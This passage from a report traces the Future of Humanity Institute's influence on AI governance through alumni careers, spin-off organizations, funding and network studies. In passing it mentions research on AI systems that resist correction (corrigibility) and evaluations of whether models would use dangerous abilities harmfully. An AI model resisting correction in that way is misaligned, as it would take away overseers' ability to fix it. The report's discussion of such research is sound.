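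FHI may have contributed at an earlier stage. Brundage hopes that common standards will stop companies from getting ahead by cutting corners on safety, the behaviour that FHI's race model predicts. He also worked with OpenAI researchers on the malicious-use report before he joined the company, so FHI perhaps helped him get the job. FHI gave him a place to work on AI policy, but he had already chosen the subject. He writes that he did so 14 years before AVERI's launch, or in about 2012, five years before FHI had a governance programme.

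AVERI is graded as having a founder link to FHI because Brundage worked there, but the grade overstates FHI's role. Nothing suggests that plans for AVERI began in Oxford, and Brundage spent years at another employer before founding it.

### Shared research and shared people

| | LawAI | Concordia AI | Cooperative AI Foundation | AVERI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Winter | Tse | Dafoe and others | Brundage and others |
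| Start | Discussions in 2019 | Probably about 2019 | Announced in May 2021 | Founded in 2025, launched in January 2026 |
| First money | Not known | Not known, later consulting fees | $15m from the Center on Emerging Risk Research | $7.5m from several donors by the launch |
| Main person with a tie to FHI or GovAI | Maas, with O'Keefe as an affiliate | Ng, with Tse as an affiliate | Dafoe | Brundage |
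| Research topic shared with FHI or GovAI | Agreements that survive advanced AI | Cooperation between China and the West | Failures of cooperation | Preventing a race that sacrifices safety |
| Grade | Staff link | Staff link | Strong founder link | Weak founder link |

The Cooperative AI Foundation has the best claim to continue work from FHI, because Dafoe started both the field of cooperative AI and the foundation while he led a team there. LawAI continues part of O'Keefe's research with GovAI, but its founder had no known job at either FHI or GovAI. It is easier to show that Concordia and AVERI each have someone in common with FHI than that they got their ideas from it, because many other people had the same concerns. Any organization that connects Chinese and American researchers will discuss the danger of a race, and anyone who has worked at an AI company can see why outsiders might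 want to check its claims.

Their known funding does not suggest a single donor either. Coefficient Giving is known to have supported only AVERI, and it provided less than half of AVERI's money. It could also have funded the other three, particularly LawAI, whose donors are unnamed, so a common funder is still possible. But the known funding weakens the idea that every organization with an FHI connection began with a large grant from the same donor.

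The grades for LawAI and Concordia are the most likely to change if more information appears. If O'Keefe or Maas took part in LawAI's discussions in 2019, GovAI may have had more influence on its purpose than Winter's title suggests. Concordia's tie to FHI would be close to a founder link if Ng helped to set it up, but if she arrived after Tse had settled what it would do, FHI supplied an experienced employee to an existing organization.

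## Careers in AI companies, governments and foundations

Many people left FHI and its governance team for AI companies, governments, universities and Open Philanthropy, all much larger than anything their colleagues founded. These institutions would exist without FHI, so the four grades of tie do not apply to them. The careers are still relevant to FHI's influence, because one manager or official who can put an idea into practice may matter more than a think tank that recommends it.

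### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

GovAI wrote when it relaunched as a nonprofit that Dafoe was heading DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team. This job had prompted GovAI's departure from Oxford. By July 2024 he was Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at the company, by then called Google DeepMind, where "frontier" refers to the most capable AI models of the day. In his biography on the page *Select Recorded Talks*, Dafoe described his job then as overseeing tests for dangerous capabilities, risk assessment and plans for reducing risks, along with the company's strategy, policy and governance for frontier AI. GovAI gives his current title as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance. The new title omits "safety", which is only weak evidence that his work has changed.

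*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper that Dafoe co-wrote, explains what such tests are for. Its lead author was Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind, who had been due to join GovAI's staff at the relaunch. The co-authors also included Leung, then at OpenAI, and Anderljung and Garfinkel of GovAI. They separated two questions about a new model. The first is whether it could do serious harm, for example by helping someone break into computer networks. The second is whether it would tend to use such abilities harmfully without being told to. A company can use the answers to decide whether to continue training the model, whether to release it, what to tell outsiders and how carefully to guard it against theft.

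In May 2024 Google DeepMind turned this kind of testing into a company procedure, the Frontier Safety Framework. Dafoe was one of three people who signed the announcement. The framework sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. The company tests its models regularly, and when one nears a threshold, it prepares measures to secure the model and limit its misuse.

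Google DeepMind would probably have published its framework without Dafoe. Anthropic and OpenAI had published comparable policies the year before, and the company would have been under pressure to follow. Its leaders also knew FHI's concerns long before they hired him. Sandberg includes a photograph of Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, speaking at FHI's 2011 conference on AI, when the company was new. Dafoe probably had more influence on the framework's content than on the decision to publish it. The framework leaves the company to judge its own models, a weakness that Brundage wants outside auditors to correct.

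Dafoe does not run all of Google DeepMind's policy work. In June 2026 the podcast *Scaling Laws* introduced another executive, Owen Larter, as the company's head of frontier policy and public affairs. Dafoe's team may therefore have little influence on a position the company takes in a debate about legislation.

Three other GovAI affiliates work at Google DeepMind. Joslyn Barnhart, now a senior research scientist there, was on GovAI's core team at the relaunch and led its applied research. William Isaac, who heads ethics research at DeepMind, and Andrew Trask, another senior research scientist, were already affiliates at the time. Shevlane has since left DeepMind to run Mantic, an AI forecasting company he co-founded.

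OpenAI hired from the same circle. Brundage worked there before he moved to AVERI, O'Keefe before he moved to the Institute for Law and AI, and Jade Leung between Oxford and the British government.

### Jade Leung in the British government

Leung helped found GovAI and was its head of research and partnerships while it was part of FHI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She then advised OpenAI on governance and policy and became its governance lead in June 2022, BusinessCloud reports. In October 2023 she became chief technology officer of the government body now called the AI Security Institute.

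In August 2025 she also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) states that she replaced Matt Clifford, reported to both Keir Starmer and the technology secretary, and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute. The government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, put the benefits of AI first and linked her work to economic growth. For about a year, the person responsible for the institute's technical work was also helping the government to benefit from the technology. If safety problems had threatened growth, she would have had to weigh one duty against the other.

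She no longer holds either post. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she was to give up both at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances. She took on two lesser roles, vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, along with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) describes the taskforce as a new body under Lord Vallance that is supposed to put AI at the centre of government. On 22 October the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, was still looking for an AI adviser, according to a Guardian report summarized in EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street*.

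When the change was announced, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited Leung with building the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government wants companies to build data centres. Ministers give generous credit in such statements, and hundreds of officials must have worked on projects of this size. The claim about the institute is the most convincing because she directed its technical work for nearly three years, from around the time it opened.

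That work also has the clearest connection to her earlier research. She had co-written the paper on testing models for extreme risks five months before she joined. Ministers had already set up the institute's forerunner to study the most advanced models, so hiring her did not give them the idea. She contributed her thinking about what to test and her knowledge of how a leading company worked.

Her work at OpenAI probably did more than her time at FHI to make her attractive to the government. When Clifford welcomed her appointment as his successor, he praised her experience in "frontier labs, VC [venture capital] and government" and did not mention Oxford. FHI may still have shaped how she used her authority. She spent several years there studying the governance of advanced AI when few employers wanted anyone to do so, and OpenAI might not have hired her without that experience.

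### Markus Anderljung in London and Brussels

Markus Anderljung, a former senior consultant at the accounting firm EY in Sweden, was GovAI's deputy director before he went to the UK Cabinet Office on secondment, according to Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung*. As a senior policy specialist there, he advised on how Britain should regulate AI. GovAI does not say when the secondment began or ended. He later became GovAI's head of policy, then its director of policy and research, and is now a principal researcher there.

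His most important public role was in the European Union, where he helped write the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft it. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anderljung as a vice-chair of its fourth working group. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gives the group's subject as "governance risk mitigation for systemic risk". This meant considering how companies should organize themselves to manage the dangers of their most advanced models, for instance by deciding who is responsible for a risk and when to report a serious incident.

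He had already worked on these questions as lead author of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. GovAI's *Markus Anderljung* features the paper and a companion piece, which argues that governments have to regulate how companies develop and release the most advanced models, not only how people use them. The code takes the same approach. Leung, one of his co-authors on the 2023 paper, worked at the time for OpenAI, which would have to follow the proposed rules.

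The European Commission received the experts' final text on 10 July 2025, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). That ended Anderljung's drafting work, although GovAI's profile of him still listed it as current in April 2026. The Commission plans to have its AI Office review the code at least every two years. Anderljung could take part in a later revision, but he has no permanent position in Brussels.

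The code is voluntary, but companies have good reason to take it seriously, because since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that break the underlying law. This gives the people who drafted the code more direct influence than most people who write think tank reports. Anderljung's share of that influence is harder to judge. Thirteen experts worked on the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others. The experts also had to stay within a law that politicians had already passed.

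GovAI may also have had less effect on Anderljung's priorities than his long career there suggests. According to The Org's *Markus Anderljung*, he had been executive director of Effektiv Altruism Sweden, the Swedish branch of the effective altruism movement. He may well have wanted to work on the risks of AI before Oxford hired him.

### Universities

Jeffrey Ding is now an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University, where his research builds on his work at FHI. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries gain power from general-purpose technologies such as electricity mainly by spreading them through the whole economy, and less by being the first to invent them. If AI follows this pattern, a government has more to gain from training engineers and helping ordinary firms use the technology than from rushing to build the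 most advanced model.

The argument challenges the assumption in FHI's model of an AI race that the winner takes everything. It is an example of someone trained at FHI using another discipline's methods to question one of the institute's central fears. The argument would not hold for a system that gave its owner a decisive military advantage within months.

Baobao Zhang, who led the governance team's research on public opinion, is an associate professor at Syracuse University. Committees of political scientists appointed her and Ding, and Open Philanthropy's view of a candidate would have carried little weight with them. This suggests that both could succeed outside the funders and organizations that surrounded FHI. As professors they can also teach students who have never heard of the institute. But they cannot direct what an AI company or a ministry does, so their influence is likely to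 be slower and harder to trace than Leung's or Dafoe's.

### From FHI to Open Philanthropy

At least three former FHI staff later became grant-makers at Open Philanthropy. Nick Beckstead had been a research fellow at the institute. Daniel Dewey had studied technical AI safety there and handled grants in the same field at Open Philanthropy. Andrew Snyder-Beattie had helped run FHI and went on to work on biosecurity at Open Philanthropy.

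Snyder-Beattie's research also suggests why he chose his subject. With Toby Ord and the biologist Michael Bonsall, he used fossil evidence to estimate the highest plausible rate at which natural disasters could wipe out humanity. That rate must be low because humans have survived for so long. The three researchers concluded that people probably create most of the danger, which is a good argument for spending money on preventing engineered pandemics.

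Beckstead, a former FHI employee, assessed whether the institute should receive its two big grants from Open Philanthropy. There is no comparable evidence that Dewey or Snyder-Beattie handled a grant to FHI or GovAI. Beckstead later ran the Future Fund, which gave away Sam Bankman-Fried's money, and resigned when Bankman-Fried's business collapsed in November 2022.

Moves like these can create a loop in which a funder pays an institute, the institute trains people, and some of them join the funder and judge applications from their former colleagues. This can narrow a field even without deliberate favouritism, because people find it easier to trust a project when they know who is running it.

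Suppose a funder receives 80 equally good applications, 20 of them from people its staff know. The staff are confident enough to fund half of the applicants they know (10) but only a quarter of the strangers (15), so the quarter of applicants they know receive 40% of the grants. If the grantees' trainees submit the next 80 applications in the same proportions, 32 will come from the familiar group, which will receive 57% of the grants at the same approval rates. The real effect should be weaker, because staff also get to know the strangers they fund and newcomers keep applying.

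Open Philanthropy's largest AI governance grants do not fit this pattern well. They went to CSET, most of whose founders came from government. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the first of these grants, had not worked at FHI. If personal ties to FHI had determined who received the money, the largest grants would probably have gone to Oxford.

The loop could still have affected smaller grants, where a funder does less research and relies more on personal judgement. It may also exist at other foundations. Longview Philanthropy gives grants to GovAI, which lists Longview's AI programme director, Michael Aird, as an affiliate. Whether he had any part in those grants is not public. GovAI's recusal rule covers only GovAI's own decisions, so Longview has to decide what its staff should do when GovAI applies for money.

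Open Philanthropy disclosed that Beckstead was the investigator, so a reader who knew his career could see the connection. It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy had a rule about grants to a staff member's former employer. A ban would have had a drawback, because former employees know things that an outsider would miss. Open Philanthropy was also frank about FHI's faults when it explained the 2017 grant, despite Beckstead's past. A sensible compromise would be to let the former employee write the assessment and have someone else decide how much to give. Open Philanthropy did something like this with two later grants to FHI by having a committee set the amounts. This helps only if the committee's members have weaker ties to the applicant than the investigator does.

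### The people missing from the lists

All these careers are impressive, but FHI's admirers and GovAI's fundraisers had reason to pick impressive ones. *GovAI*, a page on a donation site, tells potential donors that alumni have gone on to influential roles in three governments, at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and at leading universities and think tanks, but does not give the total number of alumni. ERA, the Cambridge training programme, describes its alumni page as a selection of people who are still working on the risks of advanced AI. Such lists show that people can reach these roles after a fellowship or a job, but readers can't work out from them how likely that is.

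The share of FHI's former employees who hold important posts in AI governance depends on how many people the institute employed over its lifetime. If 15 hold such posts, that is one in four if FHI employed 60 people, but one in ten if it employed 150. FHI's staff peaked at 40, but its short contracts make the larger total more plausible than that peak suggests.

One way to avoid this problem is to start with a group recorded before its members became successful. The photograph of the governance programme's launch in 2017 shows nine people. Leaving out Bostrom, who was already famous, at least five of the other eight, or 63%, went on to notable careers connected with AI governance (Dafoe, Garfinkel, Leung, Zhang and Flynn). This is better evidence than a list of people who succeeded, though eight people are a tiny sample and Sandberg chose which photograph to print.

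GovAI's relaunch announcement lists a larger group, with a core team of 11 (including Dafoe as president and Shevlane, who was about to join) and 18 affiliates. The table compares those names with the ones on GovAI's team page in November 2026.

| Position at GovAI in November 2026 | Core team at the relaunch | Affiliates at the relaunch |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 4 | 1 |
| Board | 0 | 1 |
| Affiliate | 3 | 9 |
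| Not listed | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 18 |

Eleven of the 29 no longer appear on GovAI's page. At least two of them still work in AI governance, as Miles Brundage now leads AVERI and Remco Zwetsloot leads the Horizon Institute. Some of the others may have changed careers, but the page doesn't show which. Entries for the people still listed may also be out of date. In late November the page still listed Leung in two government posts that she had been due to leave two months earlier.

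A complete list of FHI's staff would show how many former employees stayed in AI governance, and whether most of them came from the governance team or from the institute as a whole. It would need to include administrators, research scholars and doctoral students as well as senior researchers, with affiliates listed separately. For each person, it would need to give their dates of employment, what they did beforehand and where they work now.

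Nobody appears to have published such a list. The closest is the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, which is meant to record every research fellow and director but leaves out other staff. Its summary of the institute's history omits the years between 2015 and 2021, when FHI grew fastest and set up the governance team.

Even so, its early entries include people whom accounts of FHI's influence on AI usually omit. Rebecca Roache joined in 2006 to study the ethics of human enhancement. Rafaela Hillerbrand worked on decisions under uncertainty from December 2006 to October 2008. Nicholas Shackel was a research fellow in theoretical ethics, and Eric Mandelbaum spent about a year there from June 2010, working on philosophy and cognitive science. FHI hired all four before AI became its main subject. They belong in any calculation of what share of FHI's staff became AI policy experts, although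 it would be unfair to count them as failures for not becoming one.

A full list would not show how much FHI had changed anyone's prospects, because the institute chose people who were already doing well. Dafoe, Zhang and Flynn, for example, had all worked or studied at Yale and might have had distinguished careers anyway, perhaps in another field.

Part of the apparent career benefit of working at FHI may also come from having started early. Anyone who began studying the governance of advanced AI in 2017 had six years of experience by 2023, when governments suddenly wanted advisers and very few people had that much. Early researchers at Cambridge or in Washington had the same advantage.

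The Faculty of Philosophy's hiring freeze offers a possible test of whether working at FHI helped people's careers. Without the freeze, some people would probably have joined FHI in late 2020 or 2021. The freeze had nothing to do with their abilities, so they should resemble the people FHI hired shortly before. If they are now just as likely to hold senior posts in AI governance, a job at FHI may have made little difference. The comparison would be rough, because the pandemic disrupted both groups and the later one could apply to GovAI instead. It would also require the names of people FHI wanted to hire but couldn't, which probably only its former managers and the university have. A list of FHI's staff would be easier to compile from archived copies of its website.

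## How much of the AI governance sector descends from FHI

Sandberg writes that in just a few years, AI governance grew from a small team "whose primary institutional foothold was in FHI" into a network of think tanks and research institutes around the world. He is clearly right that the field was small in 2017 and is large now. Readers could also take him to mean that today's think tanks grew out of the team at FHI, which can be tested by counting how many of them did.

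Elsewhere in the same history, he writes more carefully that FHI was not the only early actor on many of its topics, and that outside associates often did most of the work of building a field. In its closing statement, FHI likewise said only that it had contributed to creating several new fields.

### Counting from other people's lists

A fair count has to start from a list compiled for another purpose, because every organization on a list built from FHI's former staff would have a tie to FHI.

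The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the organizations expected at Bletchley Park that November, including 46 under academia and civil society. Twenty-two of those 46 are not think tanks or research institutes in the ordinary sense: 12 whole universities, Oxford's school of government, three national academies, a company's laboratory, and five funders or public bodies, including Open Philanthropy. That leaves 24 organizations, a few of which mainly campaign.

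The sector can be defined more narrowly as organizations that work on AI safety through non-technical means, such as policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the EA Forum, lists 45 of them. Its author found them with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff at each work on AI safety. Excluding two companies, three government offices and Open Philanthropy leaves 39 organizations with about 369 such staff.

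The grades in the table below are this report's own. Each organization appears once, under its strongest documented tie. A funder link requires a grant, a joint project or a specific borrowed idea. Hosting a Horizon fellow does not count, nor does a general interest in AI risk, which nearly every organization on the second list has.

| Strongest tie to FHI | Summit list | Catastrophic-risk list | Staff on the catastrophic-risk list |
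|---|---|---|---|
| Spin-out | 1 (4%) | 1 (3%) | 40 (11%) |
| Founder link | 0 | 1 (3%) | 3 (1%) |
| Staff link | 1 (4%) | 4 (10%) | 56 (15%) |
| Funder link | 5 (21%) | 4 (10%) | 25 (7%) |
| Founded by a later GovAI trainee | 0 | 1 (3%) | 8 (2%) |
| No tie established | 17 (71%) | 28 (72%) | 237 (64%) |
| Total | 24 | 39 | 369 |

GovAI is the only spin-out on either list. Concordia AI has a staff link on both, and the second list also includes CSET and the two Cambridge centres. AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI that took part in the 2016 survey of researchers, has the founder link. Ough reports that Katja Grace, Owain Evans and others began the work that became AI Impacts while at FHI. The Safe AI Forum is in a separate row because its founder trained at GovAI after the team had left Oxford.

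The funder links vary. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, the RAND Corporation (a large American research organization) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is only on the second list. The Future of Life Institute funded FHI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Future Proof*, the report on extreme risks with Toby Ord as first author. The Partnership on AI is included only because GovAI says its windfall clause inspired one of the Partnership's programmes. Foundations and companies fund the Partnership, according to *Regulating Reality* (2025), a study by one of the Partnership's employees.

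RAND is a borderline case. Jason Matheny, a former FHI research associate, was its chief executive at the time of the summit. But RAND dates from the 1940s, so he was neither a founder nor an early employee.

If the first three grades count as descent, FHI's share is 8% of the summit list (2 of 24) and 15% of the catastrophic-risk list (6 of 39). Weighting the second list by staff raises its share to 27%, mostly because GovAI and the Leverhulme Centre are large. Counting only spin-outs lowers the three figures to 4%, 3% and 11%. Each figure is correct under its own definitions, so a percentage for FHI's share of the field means very little without them.

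The staff estimates are the least reliable part of the calculation. A commenter who works at the Leverhulme Centre objected that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed staff study the governance of the most advanced AI. Counting about six staff instead of 25 lowers the 27% figure to 23%.

Some of the organizations marked "no tie established" may still have one. Nobody has traced the early staff of most of them, and a few former FHI interns or scholars probably worked at some. Still, ten more organizations on the summit list would need a founder or early employee from FHI or GovAI for half of the list to descend from the institute. Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment and the Institute for Advanced Study cannot be among the ten, because they are all decades older than FHI.

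### How the choice of list affects the answer

The summit list records who was invited. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that the organizers wanted a small meeting, split roughly between ministers, company leaders, academics and civil society. Prominent organizations had the best chance of a place, regardless of how much of the world's AI policy research they did. CSET and both Cambridge centres are not on the list, which lowers FHI's share.

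There may also be a bias in the other direction. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Brendan Bordelon's article from the month before, reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. If so, the people who chose the guests were more likely to think of GovAI or Concordia than their counterparts in most other governments, who might have invited neither.

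The second list is also incomplete, omitting Horizon, the Institute for Law and AI, the Cooperative AI Foundation, AVERI and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Adding all five would raise the share from 15% to 25% (11 of 44). But all five were already known to have a tie to FHI, and the list also omits organizations without one, so 25% is too high for the sector as a whole.

A wider definition of the sector would lower the share that descends from FHI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) tracked papers on American AI policy from 27 think tanks, policy institutes and academic centres, including the American Enterprise Institute, the Aspen Institute, the Atlantic Council and Brookings. These four had been advising on public policy for decades, and they took up AI as they would any other subject that became important. Policy fields often grow this way, without their organizations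 sharing an origin.

Founding dates give Sandberg more support. Seventeen of the 39 organizations on the catastrophic-risk list existed by 2020, counting MIRI from its founding in 2000 rather than from its recent advocacy work. All six that descend from FHI are among those 17, or 35%. None of the 22 organizations founded since 2021 has an established founder or staff link to FHI, although a GovAI trainee started one of them. Less has been written about the newer organizations, so some of this difference may be due to missing information.

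Most of the sector's growth came after FHI's hiring freeze began in 2020. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the staff working on non-technical AI safety at about 100 in 2022 and 500 in 2025. It also counts 45 researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar in 2022, and more than 300 in 2025. FHI could have had a very large influence on a field of 100 people, but most of the other 400 must have come from elsewhere, including GovAI's later programmes.

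### Organizations with other origins

MIRI is five years older than FHI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, initially to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it turned to the dangers in 2005, after its staff realized that advanced AI might harm or destroy humanity. Its funding came from a small group of private donors, most importantly the investor Peter Thiel, and much later from Open Philanthropy as well.

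Nobody from FHI founded MIRI, but the two groups were in constant contact. Bostrom had talked with MIRI's members on mailing lists for more than a decade before he published *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophes. LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's readers gathered, grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog FHI started in 2006. Stuart Armstrong of FHI also wrote a 2015 paper with Yudkowsky and two of Yudkowsky's colleagues on corrigibility, the problem of designing an AI system that lets people correct it.

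Campos and Schiff treat MIRI and FHI as joint ancestors of the groups that try to reduce extreme risks from AI. Their dates for FHI are unreliable, since they say it opened in 2003, but the pairing seems right. An idea found in a later think tank, such as the fear that a machine will resist correction, therefore can't be credited to FHI without more evidence, because it may have come from MIRI.

The Future of Life Institute has yet another origin. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded it in 2014, and Elon Musk gave it $10 million soon afterwards. Tegmark already knew Bostrom's work well, because they had co-written a 2005 paper on how to put an upper limit on the risk of a natural doomsday. FHI's researchers attended the institute's conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar in California in 2017. The Asilomar conference produced a set of AI principles that several thousand researchers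 signed, according to *Activism by the AI Community* (2020).

The Future of Life Institute shared FHI's concerns from the beginning but did not come out of it. It also funded FHI's researchers. An organization's concern about extinction is therefore not enough to show that it descends from FHI.

Two further organizations belong to a separate tradition and have no established tie to FHI. The researchers Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute in New York in 2017 to study the social effects of AI systems already in use. The Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in London in 2018 and paid for it.

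Both work mainly on AI ethics, a movement that Campos and Schiff trace to older work on the ethics of engineering, computing and robots. Its main concerns include discrimination, surveillance, the transparency of AI systems and the power of those who own them. They also find that it was unusually successful for a new technology issue, since government AI strategy documents very often have long sections on ethics. Governments were therefore getting advice on AI from people whose work did not come from FHI well before most ministers had heard of existential risk.

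The catastrophic-risk list nevertheless included both institutes, with 15 staff each. The commenter from the Leverhulme Centre thought the Ada Lovelace Institute's figure was probably too high, for the same reason as his own centre's. Even people trying to separate the two traditions evidently find it hard.

### A common ancestor or a common funder

GovAI, CSET and many of the organizations they work with pay special attention to the most capable AI systems, catastrophic harm, and competition that may lead developers or states to take risks. One explanation for this shared focus is that people learned these concerns at FHI and took them to their next jobs. Another is that Open Philanthropy funded work on its own priorities, either by choosing applicants who already shared them or by giving others a reason to adapt.

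GovAI had both FHI's people and Open Philanthropy's money, so we can't use it to decide between the explanations. Organizations that had only one of these are more useful evidence.

| | Open Philanthropy paid for AI work | First money came from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| FHI people among the founders or early staff | GovAI, CSET | CSER, Cooperative AI Foundation |
| No FHI people known in those roles | Center for AI Safety, Center for a New American Security | Future of Life Institute, Ada Lovelace Institute |

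Neither the Center for AI Safety nor the Center for a New American Security is known to have drawn its founders or early staff from FHI. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million in late 2022. The following May, the center published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which hundreds of professors and the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Bostrom had argued something very close to this for years. Open Philanthropy also gave the Center for a New American Security several grants for work on advanced AI, including one in 2020 for its researcher Paul Scharre, who later recommended that governments license advanced AI systems.

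These two cases show that an organization can come to resemble FHI without employing its former staff, but not that the money caused the resemblance. Open Philanthropy looks for people who take catastrophic risks seriously, so it would tend to find grantees who already did, perhaps because they had read *Superintelligence*. Richard Danzig wrote a report for the Center for a New American Security arguing against racing for technological superiority, and that report later helped to justify the grant to CSET.

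FHI's own history is the best evidence against the funder explanation. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman described the AI race in 2013, and *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, but Open Philanthropy did not make its first large grant to the institute until 2017. FHI developed its main ideas with funding from James Martin, a reinsurer and the European Union, so those ideas cannot have come from Open Philanthropy.

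People from FHI also kept the same interests when other donors funded their work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh helped build CSER with Jaan Tallinn's money, and Allan Dafoe started the Cooperative AI Foundation with a promise of funding from a Swiss nonprofit. Both organizations work on catastrophic risk, though CSER studies many risks besides AI. According to Ough, Armstrong later co-founded a company that is trying to develop fundamentally safe AI, and Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. If they had accepted FHI's ideas only to please a donor, they would probably have dropped them once that donor stopped paying them.

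The Future of Life Institute resembles FHI more than CSET does, even though no FHI staff were among its founders and Open Philanthropy was not its first donor. The most likely explanation is that a few dozen people were reading the same books, writing on the same forums and meeting at the same conferences before most of these organizations existed. FHI was one of their main meeting places, and in 2014 it produced the most widely read book. If so, the organizations came out of a circle of people, some of whom worked at FHI.

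Money better explains how large the organizations became. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had given $330 million for work on AI risk by 2023. Its listed grants to FHI total about $20.4 million, equal to 6% of that sum. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has continued on a similar scale. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* puts Coefficient Giving's spending on advanced AI since January 2024 at more than $205 million. Transformer, an online publication on AI, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Many people could have shared FHI's ideas without this money, but far fewer could have worked on them full-time.

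After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Open Philanthropy rapidly increased its grants for AI policy, and the sector as a whole moved from technical research towards governance. Grantees changing direction together can be a sign of a dominant funder, but this shift is hard to attribute to Open Philanthropy. Governments and newspapers began paying attention to AI policy at the same time, so the organizations had good reason to make the same move without any encouragement from a donor.

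A better test would compare what an organization published before and after its first large grant. If its topics changed soon afterwards and those of similar applicants that got no grant did not, the money probably had an effect. Nobody seems to have done this for AI think tanks. RAND would be a poor first case. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity, and Matheny could decide how to spend both grants, so it would be hard to separate the effect of the money from his own influence.

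### The charge of uniform views

Critics often don't distinguish between the people and the money, and argue that a small group has come to think alike and has too much influence on governments. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, have described AI safety as a "near-monoculture". Campos and Schiff repeat the criticism. They think this is partly due to the culture that grew up around MIRI and LessWrong, which has its own vocabulary and a preference for calculation in ethics.

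The fullest study of this culture is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024). They examined four activities that hold the field together: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and competitions with cash prizes. They conclude that groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and methods of producing knowledge. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, get career advice from the same movement, join an AI company and then publish on the movement's forums. Each step makes the next more likely, without anyone having to plan the whole path.

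A later paper, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), cites Ahmed and colleagues in warning that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has a great deal of influence on policy. It proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to find faults in their work, so that outsiders can check a claim without knowing the person who made it.

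Hiring can have the same effect as publishing among friends. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet. That is sensible for a small team in a hurry, but if everyone does it, the field will keep recruiting from the same circle and will seldom include people who might have disagreed with its assumptions.

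Two studies of academic authors test part of this. *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science doctoral students at Columbia University, maps co-authorship across 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, which have 1,815 authors in total. Over 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% have more than one affiliation, but they make up over 60% of the most central quarter, measured by how often an author lies on the shortest path between two others. Elite universities are the most central institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish a lot but mostly among themselves.

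The students saw the result as a "trading zone", in which universities, companies and nonprofits exchange knowledge and money while each keeps its independence. This describes a less uniform field than a monoculture. But a larger collection of papers could look quite different. The students chose the 200 papers by hand from what people in the field consider its canon, and a reader pointed out that one training programme alone had contributed to about 185 papers.

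*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Removing the 100 authors with the most connections eliminated the paths that depended on that top 1%, and the network fragmented much faster than randomized versions of it did. If those few people changed jobs or lost interest, the two communities could largely stop learning from each other.

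The two studies are compatible. People within AI safety collaborate widely, but few of them work with the researchers most likely to challenge their priorities. Neither study is about think tanks. They also cannot show that co-authors agree, because scientists often write papers with people whose wider opinions they dislike.

The charge about policy rests on different evidence. Bordelon reported that Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, drew up a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI in April 2023. RAND got its $5.5 million grant from Open Philanthropy the same month. Alstott said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In an email, he asked people in the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White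 House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that lawmakers could adopt such policies without learning of the interests behind them. He compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had built in Washington.

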